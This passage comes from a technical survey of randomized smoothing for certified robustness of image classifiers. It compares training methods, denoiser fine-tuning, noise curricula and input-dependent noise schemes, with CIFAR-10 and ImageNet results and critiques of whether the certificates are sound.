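Jeong, Kim and Shin compare both methods against Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, using the same network design and the same σ for training and smoothing. SmoothMix uses its optional variant at the two higher noise levels. The last two columns are calculated, with the mean vote share estimated from the certified accuracy curves as before.

| σ | Training | Clean accuracy | ACR | Mean radius of correct images divided by σ | Mean vote share, correct images |
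| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 76.6% | 0.424 | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1% | 0.553 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3% | 0.562 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 65.7% | 0.525 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | SmoothMix | 61.8% | 0.737 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3% | 0.757 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 47.1% | 0.511 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | SmoothMix | 45.1% | 0.773 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
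| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2% | 0.815 | 1.9 | 0.89 |

Both methods raise the vote share on correctly classified images at every noise level, and the relative gain in ACR is largest at σ = 1.0. Vote shares still fall as σ rises under all three methods. The lower clean accuracy explains little of the gain. If the Gaussian-trained network at σ = 1.0 no longer correctly classified the 3.9 percent of test images with the smallest radii, its mean radius would rise only from 1.1σ to about 1.2σ, compared with 1.9σ for CAT-RS. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both have 44 percent clean accuracy, but ACR is 1.071 for CAT-RS and 0.875 for Gaussian training, though the test covers only 500 images.

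At the higher noise levels, the vote shares do not support the idea that a better method could correctly classify many of the noisy copies that Gaussian training gets wrong. Out of every 100 noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0, the Gaussian-trained network gets about 38 correct votes on images that it classifies correctly overall (47.1 × 0.80). CAT-RS also gets about 38, spread over fewer images. At σ = 0.5, the figures are 57 for Gaussian training and 58 for CAT-RS. The difference is larger only at σ = 0.25, where they are 70 and 73.

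The total radius can grow without extra correct votes because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Two images with vote shares of 0.80 each have radii that add up to 1.7σ. If the shares are 0.601 and 0.999, the total number of correct votes is the same and both images are still classified correctly, but the radii add up to 3.3σ. Much of the improvement at high noise could therefore come from making votes more uneven between images. Testing this would require measuring the base classifier's accuracy on all noisy copies under each training method, including copies of images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong.

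## Training at one noise level, at a mismatched level and at several

The comparisons of Gaussian training, SmoothMix and CAT-RS all used the same σ for training and smoothing. Cohen and colleagues tested this choice by holding the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varying the training noise. Certified accuracy was highest when the two were equal, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

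### Why a mismatch costs accuracy

Noise of σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 14, and noise of σ = 0.5 moves it twice as far. These distances hardly vary between noisy copies, with standard deviations of about 0.18 and 0.35. A network trained at only one of these levels therefore has no training images with the same amount of noise as those it has to label at the other.

The asymmetry probably comes from the features the network learns to use. Heavy noise in training hides fine detail, so the network relies on large shapes and average colours, which are still visible under weaker noise. A network trained with light noise can also use finer detail, which heavier noise destroys.

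In the extreme case, a model is trained without noise. In the earlier experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues, such a model had zero accuracy on at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at σ = 0.5, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 20 percent.

One can also keep the training noise fixed and vary the smoothing noise. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, then smoothed it at a range of levels with 1,000 noisy copies per image. Accuracy still traded off against radius. A single network can therefore be used at several smoothing levels, but it works best near the level it was trained for.

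### Why equal noise levels are not always best

Training at the smoothing noise level optimizes for accuracy on noisy copies. Certified accuracy at radius r depends on how many images have a vote share above the threshold for r, so the classifier that labels the most noisy copies correctly may not have the highest certified accuracy at r.

The earlier 80/20 example with two Gaussian classes shows the difference. The table assumes smoothing at σ = 1.0, exact vote shares and the best possible classifier for each level of training noise.

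| Training noise | Decision boundary | Noisy copies labelled correctly | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.17 | 83.6% | 98.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 85.3% | 97.8% | 88.8% |
| 1.0 | −0.87 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |

Training at the noise level used for smoothing gives the best accuracy on noisy copies and the worst results in the other two columns. It moves the boundary towards the rarer class, so more noisy copies of common-class inputs are classified correctly, but many rarer-class inputs end up on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

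The example leaves out the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because its classifiers are single thresholds that apply equally well to clean and noisy values. With image networks, that problem can easily outweigh any benefit from training with much less noise than the smoothing level, but a small mismatch could still help. Pal and Sulam found that the best training noise for clean accuracy generally differs from the smoothing noise. Their result is compatible with that of Cohen and colleagues, who tested one smoothing level and compared certified accuracy across radii. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other methods could improve on Gaussian training, perhaps by maximising certified accuracy at a chosen radius.

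### Training over a range of noise levels

Training a separate network for each σ is expensive. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed about three days on four graphics processors for each one. The alternative is to train a single network on many levels by drawing a new σ at random for every training image. With σ drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum σ_max, training minimises

E_(x,y) E_σ E_ε [ −log p_θ(y | x + ε) ], where σ ~ Uniform(0, σ_max) and ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

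Here p_θ(y | x + ε) is the network's score for the correct label y, and the three averages are over training images, noise levels and noise. Gaussian training at a single level is the special case in which σ is fixed.

If the network does not receive σ as an input, its ideal score for each class is an average over the possible noise levels:

p(y | z) = ∫ p(y | z, σ) p(σ | z) dσ

where z is the noisy image and p(σ | z) is the probability of each noise level given that image. The network therefore has to estimate both the class and the noise level from the same pixels.

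The second task is nearly impossible when the input is a single number. In the 80/20 example, if the training σ varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the best single boundary is at about −0.37, close to the boundary for a constant σ of 0.5. At a smoothing noise of 1.0, this classifier labels 85.4 percent of noisy copies correctly, compared with 87.1 percent for the one trained at 1.0. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 97.7 percent compared with 92.1 percent, but only because less training noise improves clean accuracy in this example.

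For an image, the noise level is much easier to estimate. If the clean CIFAR-10 image were known, σ could be estimated to within about 1.3 percent from the 3,072 noise values. The network doesn't have the clean image, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the differences between them still give a good indication of the noise level. In principle, then, a large enough network loses little by not having σ as an input.

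The practical drawback is that one network has to learn every noise level from a limited amount of training. Over 400 passes through the data with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only about 40 of the noisy copies of each image have a σ within 0.05 of 0.5. A network trained only at 0.5 is trained on 400 copies at that level. Training at other levels presumably helps too, but how much has to be measured.

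### Universal training against single-level training

Hase and colleagues call this approach universal training and credit the idea to earlier work on mixed-noise training by Lei Wang and colleagues. Hase's group trained one CIFAR-10 network with σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and others of the same design at fixed levels of 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. They trained each network for 400 passes through the data.

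They then compared accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images altered by a gradient-based attack, using 1,000 noisy copies for each prediction. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the universal network generally had a better combination of the two accuracies than the fixed-level networks, especially those trained at high noise. They conclude that in this setting it could replace networks trained at any fixed level of 0.37 or more. Only two of the four fixed levels, 0.50 and 1.00, are that high.

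This is encouraging for universal training but isn't direct evidence about certified radii, because the paper's certification experiments use only networks trained at fixed levels. The comparison also favours the universal network in one respect, because each curve varies the smoothing noise while keeping the network fixed. A network trained at 1.00 is therefore badly mismatched over much of its curve, while the universal network was trained on every level up to 1. Certifying both networks at σ = 1.00 would show whether universal training can replace training at the smoothing level.

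Hase and colleagues also test ranges of 0 to 0.25, 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 1, with perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In these tests, they combine the universal network with a second network that chooses the smoothing noise for each image. The combination does better in each range than a network trained near the midpoint, but the improvement may not come from the training.

They also describe giving σ to the universal classifier as an input, so that the classifier would not need to estimate it. They do not compare versions with and without this input, so it is unknown whether the input helps.

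### Why one denoiser can serve every noise level

Diffusion models combine both ideas, since they train on many noise levels and receive the current level as an input. A denoiser needs this information because the right correction depends heavily on σ. Suppose clean values are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noisy value is 2. The best estimate of the clean value is

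D(2; σ) = 1 + 0.25/(0.25 + σ²)

At σ = 0.25, this gives 1.8, because the noise is small and a clean value near 2 is plausible. At σ = 1.0, it gives 1.2, because most of the deviation from 1 is probably noise. A denoiser set for σ = 0.25 would leave most of the noise in place if the true level were 1.0.

In randomized smoothing, the defender adds the noise, so the denoiser can always receive the correct σ. An attacker who changes the image does not change the noise level.

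The classifier can also stay the same, because the denoiser removes most of the noise from each image before the classifier receives it. Carlini and colleagues got gains from fine-tuning the classifier, though, which shows that it is not fully adapted to denoised images.

### Fine-tuning the shared denoiser

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, keep the classifier fixed and fine-tune the denoiser instead. They aim for good results at several noise levels from one shared diffusion model, and they use the classifier's scores to correct the denoiser's mistakes. The objective is

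L = L_denoiser + λ(L_Brier + αL_AC)

The first term is the diffusion model's ordinary training loss. The constants λ and α weight the two added losses. The value of λ is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for ImageNet, and α is normally 1.

The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the classifier's scores for a denoised copy and the ideal scores, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. It applies if the classifier is right or its top score is at most 0.5. Compared with cross-entropy, it puts less emphasis on raising scores that are already high. This suits vote counting, because a vote doesn't depend on how high the winning score is. With two classes, raising the correct score from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers either loss by about 0.18, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers cross-entropy by about 0.10 and the Brier loss by only 0.02.

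The anti-consistency loss, L_AC, is for confident mistakes. It applies when two independently noised copies of an image lead to the same wrong class, which suggests that the denoiser regularly turns the image into something else. The loss adds the sum of the squared scores on the second copy, which is smallest when all classes score equally. Training therefore pushes that copy away from the shared wrong answer. (The formula has another term, meant to hold the first copy's scores in place. As printed, it compares those scores with a frozen copy of themselves, so both its value and its gradient are always zero.)

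The fine-tuning takes 50,000 steps, or about a day and a half on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. For comparison, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the same type of classifier, a vision transformer pre-trained on images and text, directly on noisy images at each σ. They do this once with ordinary Gaussian training and once with an extra loss that encourages consistent predictions across noisy copies. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

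| σ | Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Separate classifier, Gaussian | 87.0 | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Separate classifier, consistency | 84.9 | 60.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Shared denoiser | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Shared denoiser, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Separate classifier, Gaussian | 69.9 | 45.9 | 24.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.50 | Separate classifier, consistency | 67.7 | 49.2 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
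| 0.50 | Shared denoiser | 75.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.50 | Shared denoiser, fine-tuned | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| 1.00 | Separate classifier, Gaussian | 42.2 | 27.9 | 16.9 | 9.0 |
| 1.00 | Separate classifier, consistency | 43.1 | 31.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| 1.00 | Shared denoiser | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| 1.00 | Shared denoiser, fine-tuned | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 |

Even before fine-tuning, the shared denoiser beats the separate Gaussian-trained classifiers at every noise level and every radius that can be certified. Training the separate classifiers with the consistency loss closes much of the gap and puts them ahead at some radii, most clearly at radius 1.5 with σ = 1.0. After fine-tuning, the shared denoiser beats both sets of classifiers.

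One model can serve three noise levels and perform at least as well as separate models built for each level. But the denoiser adds parameters and extensive training that the separate classifiers lack, so the table cannot show whether training on several levels is itself better than training on one.

Fine-tuning helps most at σ = 1.0, where it raises certified accuracy by 3 to 4 points at every radius in the table. At σ = 0.5, it barely changes clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy by 1 to 3 points at the larger radii.

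Without fine-tuning, the smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 fails on 51.4 percent of images. No class gets a clear majority on 43.8 percent of all images, and a wrong class wins on 7.6 percent. This suggests that most of the possible gain in clean accuracy comes from turning split votes into majorities for the correct class, which the Brier loss encourages. The anti-consistency loss targets the images where a wrong class wins.

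Jeong and Shin also compare different losses, using a cascade that tries the largest σ first and moves to a smaller one if no class has a majority. With the original denoiser, the cascade has an average certified radius of 0.579 on CIFAR-10. Adding a cross-entropy loss raises this to 0.605, and using the Brier loss instead gives 0.666. The improvement therefore depends on the choice of loss as well as the additional training. Adding the anti-consistency loss lowers the average radius to 0.645 but raises clean accuracy from 77.6 to 79.6 percent, still below the original 80.5.

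Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images works about as well as fine-tuning the denoiser, at least at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rises from 50.6 percent to 52.7 with a fine-tuned classifier, 53.3 with a fine-tuned denoiser and 53.5 with both. Jeong and Shin point out that one denoiser can handle all the noise levels, while the best classifier for each level would need its own training run. This is the main advantage of fine-tuning the denoiser, which also leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

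### Noise curricula

A noise curriculum changes σ during training, usually raising it from a low value to the level used for smoothing. A simpler version is a warm start, which begins high-noise training from a network already trained at low noise or on clean images. The network is meant to learn to recognise objects first when they are easy to see, then through heavier noise.

A curriculum can help only because training does not always find the best possible classifier for its final noise level. If it did, the starting point would make no difference. High-noise training sometimes fails badly, as in the runs by Mohapatra and colleagues where accuracy on one class fell to zero. An easier start might prevent such failures.

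A warm start from clean images does not guarantee good results at high noise. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned a large pre-trained transformer with Gaussian noise. Its clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 is 87 percent, 10 points above that of the 2019 network that Cohen and colleagues trained only on noisy CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 1.0, it is 42 percent, 5 points below. The two networks also differ in design and length of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the warm start.

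CAT-RS resembles a curriculum at a fixed σ because it includes more of an image's hardest noisy copies as the image's vote share rises. However, its gains also depend on its second loss.

A controlled test would use one network design, one target level such as σ = 1.0, and the same total number of training steps in each of four runs:

1. Train at the target level throughout.
2. Raise σ in stages, then finish with a fixed number of steps at the target level.
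3. Use the same noise levels as in the second run but in random order, then finish with the same number of steps at the target level.
4. Train throughout at a constant level slightly below the target.

The first two runs would show whether the curriculum helps. The third would show whether the gradual increase matters, or only the mixture of levels. The fourth is needed because a network trained mostly at low noise may behave like one trained at a slightly lower σ. Its clean accuracy could then rise while its certified accuracy at large radii falls, and training at a constant lower σ might give the same result without a schedule.

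Each setup would need several runs from different random starting points, so that one failed run does not decide the result. The test should also compare the whole certified accuracy curve, using the same smoothing noise and number of copies for every network. For a warm start, the steps used to train the first network must count towards the total. Otherwise the warm-started network gets more training than the one it is compared with.

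### Training noise that varies with the input

Training noise can also vary by image, for instance with heavier noise for images that remain recognisable under it. This does not complicate certification, because a certificate with constant smoothing noise is valid whatever the training noise. Varying the noise by image at prediction time makes certification much harder, because an attacker who changes the image may also change σ.

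For every CIFAR-10 training image, Jeong and Shin found the smallest σ, up to 2.0, at which the vote share of the correct class falls below one half. The distribution of this critical level differs greatly between classes and is much higher for ships, which they suggest may be due to the sea in the background. A training method could limit the noise to each image's critical level to avoid copies that are too noisy to recognise.

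But if ships usually receive more noise than cats during training, the network can learn to treat heavy noise as evidence for "ship". As the earlier estimate shows, the noise level of an image is easy to detect. Smoothing with a constant σ would then mislead the network in the same way on every test image. Universal training avoids this by drawing σ at random, independently of the image and its label. Training that chooses σ for each image should therefore be compared with training that draws σ at random from the same overall distribution, to show whether matching noise levels to images helps.

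If the smoothing noise varies too, the matching rule extends naturally to training each image at its own smoothing level. This may differ little from training at constant noise, because Súkeník and colleagues prove that σ(x) can change only slowly with the image if the certificates are to be useful. For CIFAR-10 with a vote share of 0.999, certifying a radius of 1 requires every image within that distance to have a σ of at least 95.3 percent of the original's. If σ fell at that maximum rate over the distance of about 16 between two random CIFAR-10 images, it would roughly halve. A constant training level in the middle would then be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 at either end. The mismatch would be smaller in practice, because they note that useful certificates need σ to vary even less than this limit allows.

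## Choosing the noise level separately for each input

A constant smoothing noise σ applies the same noise level to images that are misclassified under light noise and images that stay recognisable under heavy noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* finds the σ that gives each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius, using the diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues. This σ varies substantially between images. Choosing σ for each image could therefore enlarge many radii without adding noise to images that more noise would cause to be misclassified.

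### How far the best noise level varies

Kung and Chen report the mean best σ for each class, using a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.5. It is 0.36 or 0.37 for cats, deer and birds, 0.42 for ships, between 0.50 and 0.53 for dogs, airplanes, frogs and horses, 0.61 for trucks and 0.84 for cars. The best σ also varies within a class, with a spread of ±0.41 around the mean for cars.

Two main methods search for an image's best σ. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary constant σ, keep the class predicted at that σ, and move σ in small steps in the direction that increases the radius. Kung and Chen object that this method is unreliable because it estimates the slope of the curve of radius against σ from as few as one or eight noisy copies of the image. They use only the sign of the slope. Each step uses about 1,000 runs of the network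 to compare the radii just above and just below the middle of the remaining range, then keeps the half on the side with the larger radius. Six steps find the best σ between 0.12 and 0.5 to within 0.006, provided the curve has a single peak. The search adds about 7 percent to the time needed to certify an image.

The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) that Kung and Chen measured on CIFAR-10.

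| Training noise | Constant σ | Search by small steps | Search by halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.448 | 0.509 |
| 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.658 |

Some of the gain comes from replacing a constant σ that was too low. Even with the better search, the network trained at σ = 0.12 has a lower ACR than the network trained and smoothed at a constant 0.25. The improvement at 0.50 is harder to explain this way, because ACR was near its peak at that level in Mohapatra and colleagues' sweep.

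### Why the largest radius is not yet a certificate

Suppose the search picks σ = 0.8 for a photograph and the formula gives a radius of 1.0. This proves that a classifier using σ = 0.8 everywhere would give the same answer for every image within that distance. But the deployed system repeats the search for each image it receives. It might pick σ = 0.3 for an altered image, and the certificate doesn't cover the prediction at that noise level.

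The earlier reversed-interval example shows an actual failure. The other class occupies only the interval from 1 to 2, and class A occupies everything else. At input 0, class A wins with σ = 0.25, and a search up to σ = 2.0 finds the largest certified radius, 2.07, at σ = 2.0. At input 1.5, the other class wins with σ = 0.25, and the search keeps that class by staying below σ = 0.74, the level at which it loses its majority. The system therefore returns different classes at 0 and 1.5, although 1.5 is well inside the radius claimed at 0. The answer changes just past 1.0, about half the claimed radius.

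Kung and Chen acknowledge that deployment may require a consistent σ. Without one, their ACR figures measure how much larger the radii could be if the right σ were known and an attacker could not affect it.

### Storing the certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues fix the problem by storing every input the system has certified, along with its label and certified region. If a new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system gives it the stored label and keeps only the part of its region inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different label but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they don't. As a result, certified regions with different labels never overlap.

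The answers now depend on the order of the inputs. In the interval example, if input 0 comes first, the system stores its region, which reaches to about 2, so input 1.5 has to take label A. If input 1.5 comes first, it keeps the other label, with a radius of about 0.46 when the vote uses 100,000 samples. Input 0 then gets label A with a radius of only 1.04.

An attacker can exploit this by submitting the altered image before anyone submits the original. The system then has no stored region to enforce, so the altered image gets whatever label its own σ produces. Two servers with separate memories could also give different answers to the same image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* adds that the dependence on earlier inputs prevents parallel processing.

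Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different labels in their experiments, so the stored regions did not change any of their reported radii. This is unsurprising for a test set, because two random CIFAR-10 images are about 16 apart, many times the usual certified radius, but an attacker would deliberately choose an image nearby.

### Letting σ change slowly

Súkeník and colleagues avoid the need for memory by requiring σ(x) to change slowly with x and accounting for the change in the certificate. Their theorem sets a strict limit on how fast σ(x) can change because, in high dimensions, the length of a noise vector determines σ almost exactly.

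A vote share of 0.999 at σ = 0.5 guarantees nothing about the prediction at σ = 0.475, even for the same image. On CIFAR-10, noise vectors at σ = 0.5 have a mean length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. A worst-case base classifier could return class A whenever the noisy copy is more than 26.6 from the original image and class B otherwise. Class A would then win 99.9 percent of the votes. At σ = 0.475, most noise vectors are shorter than 26.6, so class B would win about 80 percent of the votes.

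In general, let an input have vote share p_A at noise level σ₀ in N dimensions, and let a nearby input have a smaller noise level σ₁. No certificate based on these quantities can cover the nearby input if

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N

A similar condition limits increases in σ. The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem does not rule out.

| Vote share | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
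| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

To build a valid method within these limits, Súkeník and colleagues require the logarithm of σ to change by at most r per unit of distance. If σ equals σ₀ at the input, then at distance R it lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, so the certified radius is the largest R at which the prediction is guaranteed not to change for either one.

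Their σ depends on how isolated an image is:

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m))

Here d(x) is the mean distance to the 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level, and m is a constant. For CIFAR-10, m is 5. The idea is that isolated images tend to be far from a decision boundary. With r = 0.01, an image whose mean distance is 10 gets a σ only 5 percent above σ_b.

The noise level varies too little between inputs to have much effect. On CIFAR-10, the method improves certified accuracy at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mostly by softening the sudden drop at the radius ceiling, but it generally does worse at 0.50. Neither clean accuracy nor the spread of accuracies between classes changes significantly at any of the three levels. The calculation is too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

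The theorem limits methods in which σ differs between an input and its neighbours. If they all have the same σ, the worst case is the same half-space as in the ordinary proof, and the ordinary radius applies. The theorem therefore does not limit methods that keep σ constant around the input and change it abruptly farther away.

### A cascade from large noise to small

The multi-scale method of Jeong and Shin tries a few fixed noise levels, from largest to smallest. It stops at the first level where a class has a majority and returns that class. If no level produces a majority, it abstains.

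The certificate has to cover every level the cascade has tried. Suppose it stops at level σ_k with vote share p_k for the winner, and let p_(j,c) be the share of another class c at a larger level σ_j. Then the answer is constant within

R = min( σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_k), min over j and c of σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_(j,c)) )

The second part makes sure that no other class gains a majority at a larger σ. Suppose "cat" gets 45 percent of the votes and "dog" 30 percent at σ = 1.0, and "cat" gets 90 percent at σ = 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the vote at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But "dog" could gain a majority at σ = 1.0 after a perturbation of length Φ⁻¹(0.70), or 0.52, so the certified radius is 0.52. With 48 percent for "dog" at σ = 1.0, the radius would be 0.05.

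When an image has a majority class at the largest σ, the cascade stops there and certifies the same radius as under that constant σ. It tries smaller levels only for images on which the largest would have abstained, so its certified accuracy should be at least as high as that of the largest σ alone at every radius, apart from sampling effects. The CIFAR-10 results with the fine-tuned denoiser closely match this expectation. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

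| Smoothing noise | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 0.50 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 |
| Cascade of 0.50 and 0.25 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 |
| Constant 1.00 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 |
| Cascade of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25 | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 |

The two-level cascade gains 10 points of clean accuracy and loses almost no certified accuracy at larger radii. The three-level cascade gains 27 points over its largest noise level.

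But the cascade certifies fewer images than a small constant σ at the radii where a small σ does best. With the same denoiser, σ = 0.25 certifies 61.9 percent of images at radius 0.5, compared with 40.5 percent for the three-level cascade. The cascade stops at the largest σ that gives a majority, however narrow. So an image with a vote share of 0.55 at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, even if a share of 0.99 at σ = 0.25 would have given it 0.58.

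The cascade's other weakness is that a majority for the wrong class stops it before it reaches a better level. Before fine-tuning, the three-level cascade finds no majority on only 5.0 percent of images, compared with 43.8 percent for a constant σ = 1.0, but it returns a wrong class on 14.5 percent instead of 7.6 percent. The additional errors are a real disadvantage for a user who can act on an abstention, for instance by asking a person.

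A cascade built from separately trained networks does worse. With ordinary Gaussian training, its clean accuracy is 70.7 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the σ = 0.25 network alone. With consistency training, the cascade reaches 57.6 percent and the single network 84.9 percent. Jeong and Shin attribute the losses to inconsistent predictions between the networks, which a shared denoiser helps to prevent.

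### Certifying the choice of σ

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets σ jump between fixed values and certifies that no jump occurs near the input. Its theorem needs two radii. Within R_σ of the input, every image receives the same σ. Within R_c, the classifier smoothed with that constant σ keeps its prediction. The complete system then returns the same class for every perturbation shorter than

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

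Within R_σ, the system behaves exactly like a classifier with constant σ. The ordinary certificate therefore applies to any perturbation shorter than both R_σ and R_c, even if σ changes further away.

Keeping σ locally constant removes the restriction found by Súkeník and colleagues. The paper credits this freedom to its proof based on Lipschitz continuity, in which σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by no more than the length of the perturbation when σ is constant. But the half-space proof would work equally well, since it gives the same radius wherever σ is constant. The paper also formalizes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

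The system obtains R_σ by treating the choice of σ as a classification problem and smoothing that classifier too. A second network, the estimator, labels each noisy copy of the image with one of a few candidate values of σ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator's noise level, σ_e, is the same for every image. It is at least as large as the largest candidate, so that the ceiling on R_σ does not limit the final radius.

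Each of the two certificates may fail, so the system splits the permitted failure probability α between them. With α = 0.001, each gets 0.0005. The probability that at least one fails is then at most 0.001, whether or not the failures are related. The split lowers the radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 samples, σ = 1.0 and a vote share of 0.99.

For one photograph of a cat, with 10,000 noisy copies for each vote and σ_e = 1.0, the procedure could go like this:

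1. The estimator labels the first 10,000 copies, and 7,900 votes go to σ = 0.5. The lower confidence bound is about 0.776, so R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.776) = 0.76.
2. The system draws 10,000 new copies with σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 9,700 of them "cat". The lower bound is about 0.964, so R_c = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.964) = 0.90.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.76.

A small separate batch picks the likely winner before each vote, as in CERTIFY. After a perturbation of length 0.8, the classifier would still return "cat" with σ = 0.5. But the estimator might now choose σ = 1.0, and neither vote tested the label at that noise level. If no candidate had won a majority in the first step, the image would have had no certificate, even if its class were clear.

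At prediction time the system repeats both votes on the image it receives. It needs neither the original image nor any record of earlier ones.

### Which methods the soundness warning reaches

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, warn that input-dependent noise can invalidate a certificate, because the noise at the altered image may differ from the noise used in certification. They direct the warning at ANCER and RANCER, which adapt both the strength and the shape of the noise, so that some pixels receive more than others. They note that these methods need an extra component, such as stored noise settings, to keep their guarantees valid.

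The warning also applies to the searches by Kung and Chen and by Alfarra and colleagues when the system keeps no memory. Storing regions resolves the problem only for inputs that arrive after the original. The warning does not apply to the other three repairs, because Súkeník and colleagues allow for the range of σ at nearby inputs, the cascade's certificate includes the larger noise levels, and the dual method certifies that σ stays the same.

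Hong and colleagues propose their own method, UCAN, in three versions. Two of them use the same noise pattern for every image, so they avoid the problem. In the third, networks generate a noise strength and an average shift for every pixel of each image. They argue that this version is sound because it computes the settings from the clean image and keeps them fixed for all perturbations. Their theorem is true for a classifier with those fixed settings. But a deployed system that receives an altered image does not have the clean one, so it would have to compute new settings from the altered image. The paper's own warning therefore applies to the third version.

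The shift makes the gap especially serious. In an extreme case, the generator could recognise a cat in the clean image and add a large pattern that means "cat". The classifier would then only have to recognise the pattern, so every noisy copy would get the same label and the radius would reach its maximum. An attacker could defeat the system by fooling the generator, which is an ordinary network without a certificate. Hong and colleagues do not test for this, though they report that the generator produces large shifts to compensate for strong noise.

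The third version also produces the paper's best results. On CIFAR-10, its reported certified accuracy is 85 percent at radius 0 and 65 percent at radius 2.25, where the best earlier method in the comparison has 23 percent. These figures cannot be compared with certified accuracies for a system that must choose its noise from the image it receives.

### Training the estimator

The dual method gets its training labels from the classifier itself. For each training image, it estimates the certified radius at each candidate σ from 100 noisy copies, and it drops images with no positive radius at any σ. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies instead makes little difference to the final results.

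The simplest label would be the σ with the largest radius, but some wrong choices cost much more than others. The paper therefore uses soft labels, which give each candidate a weight proportional to the exponential of its radius:

y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

Suppose the radii at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 0, 1.6 and 0. The weights are then 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so training strongly favours σ = 0.5. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weights are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, and training penalises a wrong choice only slightly. Soft labels make the estimator pick the best σ less often, but they make large losses in radius less frequent.

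Another loss trains the estimator to choose the same σ for different noisy copies of an image, which increases R_σ but again makes the exact choice of σ less accurate. In the tests with an off-the-shelf classifier, this loss slightly lowers certified accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

Once the estimator is trained, the classifier can be fine-tuned on training images that are each noised at the level the estimator picks and then denoised. The classifier could again learn to use the noise level to predict the class, but this would not mislead it within the certified region, because the same estimator sets σ at prediction time.

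On CIFAR-10, the whole process takes about 19.5 hours on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, computing the radii for the training labels alone took about 42 hours on 128 processors.

The theorem does not require the same classifier at every σ. In the routing variant, the estimator selects both a noise level and a specialist classifier trained for that level. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, one specialist is trained for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and stronger specialists improve the combined system. The combined system's accuracy on the images sent to a specialist cannot exceed that specialist's accuracy on them.

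### Results against the cascade and constant noise

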